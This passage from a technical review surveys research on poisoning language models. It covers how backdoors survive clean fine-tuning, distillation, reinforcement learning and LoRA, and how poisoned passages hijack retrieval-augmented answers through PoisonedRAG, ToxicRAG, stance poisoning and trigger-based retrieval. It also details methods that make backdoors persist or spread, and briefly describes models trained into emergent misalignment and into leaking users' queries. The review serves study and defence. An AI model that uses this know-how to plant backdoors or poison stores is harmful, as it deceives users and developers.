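The high success rates required poisoning 0.1% of the training data, or roughly 500,000 documents of about 200 tokens each. Hu and colleagues tried smaller amounts with stated rules and the rare string, training the largest model once at each level. With 500,000 poisoned documents, the agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 20.0% of prompts after all the clean training. The figure was 0.8% with 50,000 documents and, as already mentioned, 1.4% with 2,500.

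Using a twentieth of the poison should not make an attack work better. The two lower figures represent only about 8 and 14 of roughly 1,000 test prompts, and Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to chance. On single tries, the rates were 0.04% and 0.07%. The agent never ran the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so a weak backdoor probably survived.

A model with 1.7 billion weights, trained on 40 billion tokens that included 50,000 poisoned documents, ended at 20.8% with the rare string. The larger model, trained on 100 billion tokens with the same number of poisoned documents, ended at 0.8%. Poisoned documents made up a larger share of the smaller model's training set, which may explain the difference, but with only one run of each model, it could also be due to chance.

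Although 250 poisoned documents were enough to make newly pretrained models produce gibberish, all five runs with that number ended with no poisoned behaviour. These runs covered both triggers and included one model with 4 billion weights. With the ordinary string as the trigger, 2,500 documents also left no poisoned behaviour in the two smaller models. In the largest model, that trigger begins to work somewhere between 250 and 500,000 documents, but the threshold is unknown.

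### What could explain the disagreements

Neither the stage at which poison enters nor the amount of later training explains by itself why some backdoors last longer than others. Hubinger and colleagues planted lasting backdoors through fine-tuning, but the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted in GPT-3.5 Turbo the same way mostly disappeared after further training on 100 examples. Llama lost its backdoor after 100,000 clean examples, while the agents kept theirs after five passes through a larger set.

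The content of the later training probably matters more. Safety data contains many refusals of harmful requests, which is the behaviour a jailbreak backdoor has to reverse, and the jailbreak was the only one of the four pretraining attacks to fail. Few assistant datasets cover meaningless text after a rare string, or which command goes with a certain file path. Training on the German questions with English answers addressed the unwanted behaviour directly and removed most of it with little data. Llama is an exception, because training on harmless instructions alone eventually erased its jailbreak backdoor.

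Evidence on model size is mixed. Backdoors lasted better in larger models in *Sleeper Agents*, and the final success rate of the ordinary string rose from 13.1% to 51.9% and then 92.7% across the three sizes of agent. But each figure is an average of three runs, and the runs behind the 51.9% ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. Zhang and colleagues found a clear effect of size only for repeating the prompt. In the web-comment experiment by Graf and colleagues, larger models kept less of the bias after clean fine-tuning. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, compared fine-tuning attacks under the same conditions and found that their success depended on the model and did not rise steadily with size. One backdoor that had spread almost perfectly between languages in larger models did not spread at all in models with 1 billion to 4 billion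 weights.

Researchers also measure success in different ways. The same result can be reported as a 10.5% success rate over 32 tries or 1.8% on single tries, and a shift in the probability of two sentences may never change what a user reads. These experiments differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show how much each factor contributes.

### Fine-tuned descendants

Many companies build products by fine-tuning an open model that somebody else trained. Fine-tuning starts from the original model's weights, including any backdoor in them, so the backdoor remains unless the company's own training removes it.

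Further training sometimes removes very little of the poisoned behaviour. In tests on 17 backdoored language models, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) found that one pass of fine-tuning on clean data left the average attack success rate at 99%. In coding agents, Zhan and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning cut the rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%, but most of what remained survived subsequent reinforcement learning.

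The same cleaning procedure can also give different results on different backdoors. *TARE* (2026) tested the fine-tuning defence from BackdoorBench, a standard collection of attacks and defences for image classifiers. After fine-tuning, backdoors installed by the benchmark's own method still worked 1.5% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those installed by the *TARE* researchers. They conclude that the amount of clean data controls the outcome. A company that fine-tunes a borrowed model on a small dataset therefore has little reason to assume that it has cleaned the model, even if the same method worked on another one.

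### Distilled descendants

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The student does not receive the teacher's weights, so a backdoor can pass to it only through the teacher's outputs.

Those outputs may be text that the teacher has written, or the probabilities it gives to each possible next token, which the student learns to match. Suppose a teacher would begin its answer to a question with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 10% of the time. A single written answer will probably begin with "Sure", so a student trained on it would learn nothing about the 10%. Training on the probabilities includes that information, and a backdoor may leave traces in the probabilities of such unlikely tokens even when the trigger is absent.

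Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, tested both forms of distillation with teachers that refused at least 98.5% of requests containing a trigger. The students saw no examples of the backdoor. Students trained on written text refused 1.7% of triggered requests on average, slightly fewer than the same models had refused before distillation. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities on ordinary questions refused 31.0% on average. One student the same size as its teacher reached 85.5%, and a smaller model from the same family reached 56.5% with the same trigger. Most of these figures come from a single training run.

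The 85.5% came from a trigger made of several common words. The idea comes from *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025), which reported that existing backdoors in language models do not reliably pass from teacher to student during distillation. A rare trigger almost never occurs in the student's training data, so the student has little chance to learn what it does. Common words do occur there separately, and the teacher's probabilities around them carry some information about the backdoor. The full combination is still rare enough that ordinary users do not set it off.

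The students also worded their refusals differently from the teachers. The exact sentence the teachers had learned appeared in 0% of the students' answers, including those of the student that refused 85.5% of the time. A developer who checks a student only for the teacher's known output could therefore miss an inherited backdoor.

In image classifiers, whether a backdoor passes from teacher to student also depends on the data used for distillation. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, distilled teachers with four common kinds of backdoor, using only clean images. The attack success rate fell from over 96% in the teachers to under 1% in the students. They then designed an attack that uses visual patterns already present in many clean images. The attacker relabels 3–5% of the teacher's training images, all containing the chosen pattern, and later adds that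 pattern to other images to activate the backdoor. Because the pattern also appears in clean images, the student learns the teacher's response to it during distillation, and the attack still worked 95–99% of the time in the students. The success rate fell to zero when the student's training images included none from the attacker's target class.

The student's prompts may also contain the trigger if an attacker has poisoned the sources the developer collects them from. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) distilled backdoored teachers from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families into students using 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained a trigger for a fixed refusal. When the trigger was at the end of the prompt, the students refused 95–97% of the time.

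Much of this behaviour came from new poisoning in the students' training data rather than from the teacher. Sumit and colleagues trained other students without a teacher, pairing the 150 triggered prompts with the refusal and the other prompts with answers written by people. The Llama and Gemma students still refused 87–93% of triggered requests. Only the Qwen student, the smallest at 0.5 billion weights, needed a teacher to learn the behaviour. Without one, it refused about 10% of triggered requests.

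Different inputs can also trigger a student's backdoor than trigger its teacher's. The Qwen teachers that had learned the trigger at the end of a prompt refused after almost any two-letter string there, while their students refused after only 44% of the wrong strings. Gemma teachers responded to the trigger anywhere in a prompt, but students that had seen it only at the end responded only there. Sumit and colleagues therefore advise developers to test teacher and student on the same prompts, with the trigger in several positions.

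## Why clean training can leave poison in place

Training corrects the errors a model makes on the training data. A backdoored model behaves normally when the trigger is absent, so it makes no unusual errors on clean data. Suppose a poisoned coding agent handles every example in a clean dataset well but would leak a password if it saw the trigger. The loss on the clean data does not measure that leak, so training on that data does not directly discourage it.

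According to *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024), fine-tuning often leaves a model in a "backdoor region", where it does well on clean inputs but still gives the attacker's answer to triggered ones. A repaired model must also stop responding to the trigger, but fine-tuning optimizes only for performance on clean inputs.

Clean training may leave some of the weights behind a backdoor unchanged. A language model converts each input token into a list of adjustable numbers. If a rare trigger token never appears in the clean data, and the model uses that token's list only to process input, the list has a gradient of zero and normally stays the same. Most other weights process text both with and without the trigger, so clean training changes them and can weaken or strengthen the backdoor as a side effect.

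### The effect of one clean step

Zhan and colleagues use gradients to estimate this side effect. They define the backdoor loss as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the attacker's response when the trigger is present. A strong backdoor has a low loss. If the probability is 90%, for instance, the loss is about 0.105.

One step of clean training changes the weights by −η times the clean gradient, where η is the learning rate. For a small step, the change in any loss is roughly its own gradient multiplied by the change in the weights, which gives:

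change in backdoor loss ≈ −η × (backdoor gradient · clean gradient)

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two slopes for each weight and adds up the results. Gradient matching uses the same arithmetic, but here the step comes from the developer's clean data.

Suppose a model has two weights, the backdoor gradient is (2, 1) and the learning rate is 0.01. The table shows how three clean gradients would affect a backdoor that starts with a probability of 90%.

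| Clean gradient | Direction | Inner product | Change in backdoor loss | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Aligned | 3 | −0.03 | 92.7% |
| (−2, 1) | Opposed | −3 | +0.03 | 87.3% |
| (1, −2) | Perpendicular | 0 | 0 | 90% |

In the aligned case, clean training strengthens the backdoor. For a behaviour unrelated to the clean task, the perpendicular case may be the most natural starting assumption, because two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

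The backdoor's initial strength also affects how well it survives clean training, but differences in strength can be invisible in the attack success rate. A backdoor could appear to work every time whether the model gives the attacker's response a probability of 99% or 99.99%. But in a simple model with two possible responses, the backdoor gradient at 99.99% is only about a hundredth as large as at 99%, so an opposing clean step at first weakens the backdoor only about a hundredth as much.

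### Evidence from coding agents

Zhan and colleagues tested this account on three Qwen coding models with 3 billion, 7 billion and 30 billion weights. The backdoor made an agent upload a credentials file when the trigger appeared in its instructions or in code it was reading. The researchers then fine-tuned each model for 3,000 steps on 5,000 clean records of agents solving software problems, none from the tasks used for the poison. They followed this with reinforcement learning on clean tasks.

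The attack success rates in the table come from one try on each of 100 triggered prompts. Strength is the negative logarithm of the backdoor loss. Compatibility is the inner product of the two gradients divided by the length of the backdoor gradient, so a negative value means the gradients oppose each other. The researchers measured strength and compatibility before the clean training.

| Model size | Strength | Compatibility | Success before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
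|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 9.5 | −0.121 | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 10.9 | −0.079 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 10.0 | −0.135 | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Compatibility was negative in all three models, so the formula correctly predicted that fine-tuning would weaken the backdoor. The 7-billion-weight model had the strongest backdoor and the least opposed gradients, and it kept more of its poisoned behaviour than the other two. Three models are too few to tell which factor mattered more. The researchers also calculated compatibility using different clean data from the fine-tuning data.

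In a more controlled test, they compared versions of one backdoored model that differed in strength but all had a compatibility close to zero. After the same clean fine-tuning, the weakest backdoors worked 23% of the time and the strongest up to 95%. When they held strength nearly constant, survival generally rose with compatibility, though not at every step.

A real attacker might achieve lower percentages than those in this controlled test, because Zhan and colleagues ran it with an earlier division of their data, in which some of the attacker's clean examples were also in the developer's fine-tuning set. With that overlap, the ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-weight model kept a success rate of 40%, compared with 20% when the tasks were fully separate. Still, attackers who prepare a model before releasing it can make its backdoor stronger and more compatible with clean training.

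The size of the clean gradient also affects the result. As a model fits its training data, its loss and gradient shrink, so further passes through the same data change it less. This may explain why new records weakened the attack more than repeated ones when Zhan and colleagues kept fine-tuning the 7-billion-weight model. Another 3,100 steps on the same records lowered the attack success rate only from 20% to 17%, and it was still 16% after a further 800. When they switched to 4,871 new records, it fell to 2% after 3,100 steps. However, the new records were of failed attempts at software problems, and the model trained on them for longer, so their novelty may not be the only reason.

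### What one step cannot predict

The formula describes a single small step, while fine-tuning takes thousands. Both gradients change along the way, and the formula leaves out the curvature of the loss. Suppose the backdoor loss is 50x², where x is the distance of one weight from its best value for the backdoor. At x = 0 the slope is zero, so the formula predicts that clean training will have no effect on this loss. Moving the weight by 0.01 raises the loss by only 0.005, but 100 such moves in the same direction raise it by 50, which would erase the backdoor.

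*BadCLIP++* (2026), a study of models that link images with text, derives a separate limit on how much of a backdoor one training step on clean data can erase. That limit also depends on the angle between the gradients, and a backdoor in a flatter region of the loss can withstand larger steps.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements that support the general idea but do not fit the formula exactly. In a small language model, the cosine between the backdoor and clean gradients was 0.20 for an ordinary backdoor, and clean fine-tuning cut its success rate from 100% to 70%. As expected, a backdoor with a higher cosine, 0.60, survived better, staying at 100%. But the formula predicts that the ordinary backdoor should have become slightly stronger, because its cosine was also positive. Curvature could account for the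 difference, as could the fact that the paper measured gradients with respect to the output of the model's last layer rather than the weights.

### Why reinforcement learning may not help

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts. Zhan and colleagues used a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts each task several times and a program scores each attempt. Training then makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. If no attempt includes a certain action, training does not directly change how likely that action is.

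A backdoored agent is unlikely to take the malicious action during training if it never encounters the trigger. The agents in this study did not take it on any of 100 clean prompts at any point the researchers checked during reinforcement learning, so the score had no malicious actions to penalize.

*Malice in Agentland* (2025) found the same with an agent that handles a shop's customer requests. After three passes of reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks, the agent completed 45.3% of test tasks, up from 35.4%. The backdoor, which leaked customers' data, still worked 99.6% of the time, down from 99.7%. Training on tasks that contained the trigger might not have removed the backdoor either, because the reward depended only on completing the task. An agent that leaked the data and then completed the task would have received the full reward.

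Reinforcement learning also tends to change a model less than supervised fine-tuning does. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that the more a model's answers on a new task differ from those it gave before training, the more it forgets, and that reinforcement learning reached the same performance on the new task with a smaller change. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise found that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting. Both results concern ordinary abilities, but they probably apply to backdoors too, because a backdoor is also learned.

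The coding experiment does not isolate this effect, because the reinforcement learning stage also used a learning rate at most a hundredth of that used in fine-tuning and lasted 150 steps instead of 3,000. The small changes in attack success may be partly due to how little training took place.

If a poisoned behaviour earns a reward, clean reinforcement learning can make it far more common. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) poisoned fine-tuning data to make models send users' questions to an attacker's server, which replied with correct answers. The models did this at most 0.2% of the time before reinforcement learning, but afterwards they did it on 40–98% of prompts like those used in training and 13–30% of unfamiliar ones, even though the attacker had not touched the training tasks or the scoring.

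One model, Qwen3-8B, did not contact the server in the first 144 steps. It wrote 64 answers per step, so a behaviour with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear about once every 156 steps. Once the model had tried the server and scored well, training made the behaviour more likely, which led to more high scores. By step 300 the model was sending nearly every question to the server. The same training did not amplify the behaviour in 600 steps when the fine-tuning data contained less poison, perhaps because the model hardly ever tried it. Lai and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to suppress behaviour that lowers the reward, and not to amplify behaviour that doesn't affect the reward.

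### Frozen weights

Many developers fine-tune only a small number of weights to save memory and computing time. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), they freeze each original table of weights, W, and train a correction to it:

W′ = W + s × BA

B and A are two narrow tables, and s sets the size of the correction. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a width of 16, B and A together contain 131,072, less than 1% as many. If W contains a backdoor, clean training can only add a correction to counteract it, and the backdoor itself stays in W.

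*Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gan and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on models that classify text. In one test with LLaMA, a backdoor still worked 14.19% of the time after the researchers fine-tuned every weight on clean data, but nearly 100% of the time after they used LoRA or any of three similar methods. The number of trainable weights seemed to matter among those methods too. In another model, the average success rate was 90% after one of them and 59% after a variant that trained more weights.

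Fine-tuning every weight is not a dependable remedy, however. In a set of 18 tests reported by Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, backdoors worked 84–100% of the time after LoRA and 9–100% of the time after full fine-tuning. The worst results for full fine-tuning came when the poison consisted of film reviews and the clean task was judging grammar. There the backdoor always kept a success rate of at least 98%. (Several figures in the two papers are identical, so they should not count as independent confirmation.)

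Luong and Chen argue that LoRA's main weakness is the size and direction of the correction, rather than the small number of weights. Suppose that on a triggered review, the frozen weights put the attacker's label 10 points ahead of the right one, and the correction adds 2 points to the right label. The attacker's label still wins, and would lose only if the correction were more than five times as large. When the researchers enlarged the correction after training, the attack success rate stayed high up to a certain size and then dropped sharply, but very large corrections also made the model worse on clean text.

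They suggest the corrections stay small because the poisoned models already do well on the clean task. One poisoned model classified 86% of clean reviews correctly before any fine-tuning on that collection, so training had few errors to correct.

The backdoor's location could also explain an apparent exception, the GPT-3.5 Turbo backdoor, which may have been easier to undo because few weights changed. Souly and colleagues planted it through the same fine-tuning service they later used to remove it, so the clean training could probably change the weights that contained the backdoor.

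### Methods that prevent forgetting

Companies that fine-tune a model repeatedly often try to preserve what it has already learned, and this can preserve a backdoor as well. Cui and colleagues took a model with 1.5 billion weights that judged whether film reviews were favourable, and planted a backdoor designed to persist. They fine-tuned the model on clean reviews, then on mathematics and programming. The table shows the results of three ways of doing the second round. Replay means mixing in clean reviews from the earlier task, and freezing means leaving part of the model unchanged.

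| Second round | Attack success | Accuracy on reviews | Accuracy on programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, new tasks only | 67% | 80.8% | 45.8% |
| All weights, with replay | 100% | 87.8% | 46.2% |
| Partial freezing | 100% | 95.0% | 9.8% |

The backdoor weakened only when the model also lost some of its ability to judge reviews. Replaying clean reviews restored much of that ability and all of the backdoor. The gradient account may explain this, because the researchers had designed the backdoor's gradient to align with the review task's, and replay brought back the clean gradient that supported the backdoor.

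Ordinary backdoors were much less durable, even with replay. The success rate of one in the same model fell from 46% to 0% after training on the clean reviews. For another, in a Llama model with 1 billion weights, the rate fell from 87% to 4%, then to 2% after the second round.

### Why general faults and false beliefs fade differently

A fault that needs no trigger can affect a model's predictions on ordinary training examples, which raises the loss. If poisoning has cut the probability of a correct word to 10%, the loss on that word is about 2.3, and training on each clean example that contains it in the same context raises the probability again. The best case for the defender is a question with two possible answers. Making the true answer more likely makes the false one less likely by the same amount, so the gradients for the two answers point in exactly opposite directions.

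Clean training counteracts poisoning only if the clean data covers the poisoned subject. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) describes models that had learned false capitals for certain countries. When Qwen models trained for another 2,048 steps on clean data that left out those countries, their false answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the corresponding true statements suppressed the false answers. Other model families also kept their false answers when the clean data did not mention the countries. Missing coverage may also have helped the false beliefs that Zhang and colleagues planted during pretraining to persist, since data for training an assistant is unlikely to cover every pair of products or facts.

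Correcting a model's answer to a direct question may not remove the poison's effect on other tasks. *Misinformation Without Triggers* also found that a model that names the right capital can still make a wrong decision in a task that depends on that fact. A developer therefore needs to test whether the model uses a fact correctly as well as whether it can state it.

Broad damage can also outlast clean training. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) found that continued pretraining on low-quality Twitter/X posts made four language models worse at reasoning and at understanding long texts. Further instruction tuning and clean pretraining improved the models but did not restore their original performance. Clean training can counteract general damage but still be too little to undo it.

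Apparent recoveries need checking too. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it give harmful or dishonest answers on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in the length of the training answers largely explained why a few good examples seemed to reverse the effect almost immediately. After removing those differences, the researchers could make the models misbehave and recover repeatedly.

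Clean data can also turn a general fault into one that appears only in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good assistant behaviour. Harmful answers to ordinary questions almost disappeared, but they were about ten times as common, at 0.41%, when the prompt asked for an answer in a format resembling the insecure code. The comparison is imprecise because that rate represents only about ten answers in 2,400.

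Mixing the two kinds of data in a single round of training made the difference much clearer. When 20% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary prompts but 22.3% of prompts with the code-like format. The format worked like a trigger, although nobody had planted one. The good examples were ordinary conversations, so they counteracted the harmful behaviour much more in ordinary prompts than in ones that looked like code.

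## How poisoned documents take over retrieved answers

A language model reads a poisoned passage in a retrieval store afresh each time a search returns it, so the poison does not have to survive clean training. To affect an answer, the passage must first rank among the k best matches for the user's question, because the model receives only those. The model must then base its answer on the passage's claim, even if other passages or its own training contradict it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition.

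### Retrieval and adoption

Suppose a system retrieves the five highest-scoring passages for each question, and no genuine passage scores above 0.80 for one question. If an attacker adds five passages that score 0.95, the model receives those five and no genuine ones, whether the store holds 10,000 genuine passages or 10 million.

Adding genuine passages protects this question only if some of them match it better than the poisoned passages do. Adding even a million passages about other subjects would not help. Two new passages scoring 0.97 would take the first two places and leave three for the attacker.

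When the context contains both kinds of passage, the outcome depends on how often the model sides with the poison. Adding up over every possible number of poisoned passages, j, from 1 to k gives:

attack success rate = sum of (probability that the search returns j poisoned passages) × (probability that the model then adopts the claim)

In an appendix to the 2024 version of *PoisonedRAG*, Zou and colleagues measured the second factor by varying how many of the five passages were poisoned. On questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google search queries, the model gave the attacker's answer 48% of the time with one poisoned passage, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five. If the search returned one poisoned passage for half of the questions and none for the rest, the attack would succeed about 24% of the time.

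When one false passage appeared among four genuine ones, the model gave the false passage's answer almost half the time, so it was not simply following the majority. However, some of the genuine passages may not have contained the answer, since the system answered only 70% of these questions correctly without any attack.

The two conditions can conflict. A passage that repeats the question matches it closely but offers no answer, while a persuasive false article may rank too low to reach the model. Zou and colleagues compared their attack with others designed to meet only one condition. On Natural Questions, texts that repeated the question filled every retrieved place but produced the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. False claims written without regard to the search filled 48% of the places and succeeded 69% of the time. Texts optimised to force the false answer out of a model never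 appeared in the search results and succeeded 2% of the time. Passages designed to meet both conditions filled 96% of the places and succeeded 97% of the time.

### PoisonedRAG: five passages for one question

In PoisonedRAG, the attacker chooses a question and a false answer, then adds five passages to the store. The attacker cannot read the store or query the language model that answers users. The attacker knows nothing about the embedding model in the black-box version, but has a copy of it in the white-box version and can adjust the wording of each passage to raise its retrieval score.

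Zou and colleagues tested the attack on three stores. Natural Questions had 2.7 million passages from Wikipedia, HotpotQA had 5.2 million, also from Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO had 8.8 million from web pages. HotpotQA's questions often require several facts. The researchers attacked 100 questions in each store, each with a single factual answer. The table shows the attack success rates for the black-box version.

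| Language model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92% | 98% | 89% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 93% | 92% |
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion weights | 97% | 98% | 96% |
| LLaMA-2, 13 billion | 95% | 98% | 91% |
| Vicuna, 7 billion | 88% | 94% | 89% |
| Vicuna, 13 billion | 95% | 97% | 92% |
| Vicuna, 33 billion | 91% | 96% | 89% |

Knowing the embedding model made little difference. The white-box version succeeded at least 90% of the time in 23 of the 24 combinations and 74% of the time in the other. A passage that closely resembles the question will rank highly under most embedding models, so the attacker does not need to know which one the system uses.

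The researchers counted a response as a success if it contained the attacker's answer anywhere, even if the response rejected that answer. When they read the responses themselves, the success rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92% for GPT-4 and from 92% to 87% for GPT-3.5. All the models are several years old, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

A larger store gave no protection, as the example with five places would suggest. When Zou and colleagues tested the same questions on a store of 21 million passages from English Wikipedia, the black-box attack succeeded 94–100% of the time. It succeeded less often against an agent that chose its own searches and reasoned between them, with rates of 72% on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS-MARCO.

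For 1,000 questions the attacker had not targeted, the search returned poisoned documents from the black-box attack only 0.3% of the time, and none of the answers changed. An operator who tested the system on a random sample of questions would almost certainly have noticed nothing. The black-box attack still succeeded 79–93% of the time after GPT-4 rephrased the targeted questions, so users did not have to repeat the attacker's exact wording.

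Some attacks failed because the search also returned genuine passages, and the model based its answer on those instead. Others failed because the poisoned text mentioned the right answer, which the model then gave.

### One passage for one question

An attacker may be able to add only one document. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, which uses a single passage per question to present the true answer as outdated. Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed AuthChain in *One Shot Dominance*. AuthChain supports the false answer with a chain of invented evidence and an appeal to authority.

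*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined these ideas. Its poisoned document acknowledges the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it and attributes the new answer to several institutions. A model may be more likely to accept this than a bare contradiction, because the story also explains why the genuine passages give a different answer.

The comparison used four language models with 4 billion to 8 billion weights and limited each attack to one poisoned document per question. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates among the four models. One version of CorruptRAG fills in a fixed template, and the other has a language model rewrite the result.

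| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, limited to one passage | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 47–58% | 39–49% | 28–45% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

On Natural Questions, a poisoned document came first in the search results for 90% of questions under PoisonedRAG but for only 47% under ToxicRAG. Even so, PoisonedRAG's documents were not the most persuasive. When a model receives several passages, their content can matter more than their order.

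The experiment used very small stores, so these rates do not show how well ToxicRAG would work in a large one. The researchers kept only the passages that the datasets' compilers had linked to the chosen questions, which left 115–127 genuine passages for Natural Questions, 200 for HotpotQA and 9,139 for MS-MARCO. They then added 100 poisoned documents, one per question, which made up almost half of the Natural Questions store and a third of the HotpotQA store.

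In such a small store, a search will often return poisoned documents written for other questions. The study counted any poisoned document as a hit, whichever question it was written for. On Natural Questions, an average of 2.35 of the five retrieved documents were poisoned, though only one had been written for the question being asked. The store also held little more than one relevant genuine passage per question, so there was hardly any genuine text to compete with the false claim.

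The MS-MARCO result is probably the most informative, because poisoned documents made up only about 1% of that store. The search returned a poisoned document for 66% of the questions, and the models gave the false answer for 61–63%. This suggests that ToxicRAG failed there mainly when the search didn't return its documents, and that the models nearly always gave the false answer when it did.

The ranking of the attacks is also uncertain. Each figure comes from one run, different attacks may have faced different questions, and the model that wrote the poisoned documents also judged whether they had worked. On Natural Questions, ToxicRAG beat AuthChain by 5–9 percentage points. But the paper also reports a second experiment, apparently with the same settings, in which ToxicRAG's success rate against one model was 71% instead of 88%. That 17-point difference is much larger than ToxicRAG's lead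 over AuthChain.

### One topic: true but one-sided documents

An attacker may be able to influence opinion on a topic using only accurate documents. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, studied stance poisoning, in which every added document is accurate but all of them argue for the same side of a controversial issue. A fact-checker could approve each document and still miss the attack, because the bias comes from which documents were chosen.

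The researchers used 210 questions on 42 controversial topics and a store of about 52,000 documents. They had a language model write documents that each argued for one side of a topic, and added two to seven per topic to the store. The model wrote 588 documents in total, counting both sides. Two people checked 252 of these and, after a review of doubtful cases, judged all 252 to be one-sided but supported by their sources.

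A separate model classified each answer as supporting the proposition (+1), neutral (0) or opposing it (−1). The stance score is the average of these values. For example, if 55 of 100 answers support the proposition, 27 are neutral and 18 oppose it, the score is +0.37.

Without poison, the score was +0.04. The table shows how it changed with the amount of poison when Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the answers. The share is the average for each topic, counting only documents that argue about that topic.

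| Documents added per topic | Share of the topic's documents | Score with supporting poison | Score with opposing poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4% | +0.12 | −0.13 |
| 4 | 11.9% | +0.23 | −0.20 |
| 5 | 14.4% | +0.30 | −0.23 |
| 7 | 18.9% | +0.37 | −0.33 |

The effect grew steadily because the attacker was competing with genuine documents on the topic, as in the Nightshade experiments on image generators. The search gave the attacker an advantage. At the highest level, supporting poison made up 18.9% of the topic's documents but about 35% of the passages the model received. The poisoned documents may have been closer matches than ordinary text because the researchers wrote them specifically about these issues.

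Four other models also moved in the attacker's direction at that level. Their scores ranged from +0.32 to +0.50 with supporting poison, and from −0.10 to −0.42 with opposing poison. Google's Gemma 4 moved least in both directions, but it had more refusals and blocked answers than the others, and the researchers excluded those cases.

A stance score describes a whole set of answers, so it cannot show how far any one reader's answer changed. The study also used only English text, a single embedding model and poison written by a language model. But the attacker did not have to predict what anyone would ask, as most attacks on a single question require. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier attack, Topic-FlipRAG, that also targets opinions across many related questions, but it edits documents and adds optimised text to make them rank higher.

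### One trigger: poison that only some searches find

In a backdoored model, the trigger changes how the weights process a prompt. In a poisoned store, it can change which passage the search returns, so the language model itself needs no backdoor. The attacker looks for a passage that satisfies:

score with the trigger > cut-off ≥ score without the trigger

A poisoned passage reaches the model only if it scores higher than the last genuine passage that would otherwise be included. Suppose that cut-off is 0.80 for a question about holiday rules. A poisoned passage that scores 0.40 for the plain question is left out, but if adding the trigger word to the question raises its score to 0.90, it is included. The same passage has to work for questions on many subjects, so it must match the trigger closely enough to outweigh everything else in the question.

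*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses two attacks of this kind. BadRAG links poisoned passages to natural triggers, such as words connected with a certain subject. Phantom's poisoned text is designed to be retrieved and also contains commands for the language model. Phantom therefore combines a backdoor with indirect prompt injection, and the damage depends on which commands in a retrieved document the model will follow.

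Some attacks plant the backdoor in the embedding model instead. Xu and colleagues describe one that poisons the model's fine-tuning data so that it places questions containing the trigger close to the attacker's passages. If an operator deleted those passages, the search system would still respond to the trigger. Researchers have also adapted poisoned retrieval to agents' memories and to knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between people, places and things.

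### General attacks: one passage for many questions

A general attack on a retrieval store needs passages that reach the model whatever the user asks. *RevPRAG* (2024) describes a 2023 attack by Zhong and colleagues that changes a passage's tokens step by step to bring its embedding closer to those of a large set of sample questions. The resulting passage looks like random characters to a person, but the search treats it as relevant.

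One poisoned passage can be retrieved for many questions if the questions are similar enough. Suppose the cosine between the embeddings of any two questions in a large set is c. A passage whose embedding points in their average direction has a cosine of about √c with every one of them. If the questions concern a single subject and c is 0.81, the passage scores 0.90 for all of them and outranks genuine passages that score 0.80. If the questions are mostly unrelated and c is 0.25, it scores only 0.50 and ranks below them. Covering every subject would therefore take several passages, each aimed at a different group of questions. Xu and colleagues describe an attack called UniC-RAG that groups its target questions this way.

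This limit does not apply to every system. Many search programs rank passages by the inner product, which is the cosine multiplied by the lengths of the two embeddings. If all other embeddings have length 1, a poisoned passage whose embedding has length 2 and a cosine of 0.50 scores 1.0, so it outranks a genuine passage with a cosine of 0.80. The PoisonedRAG experiments used the inner product by default.

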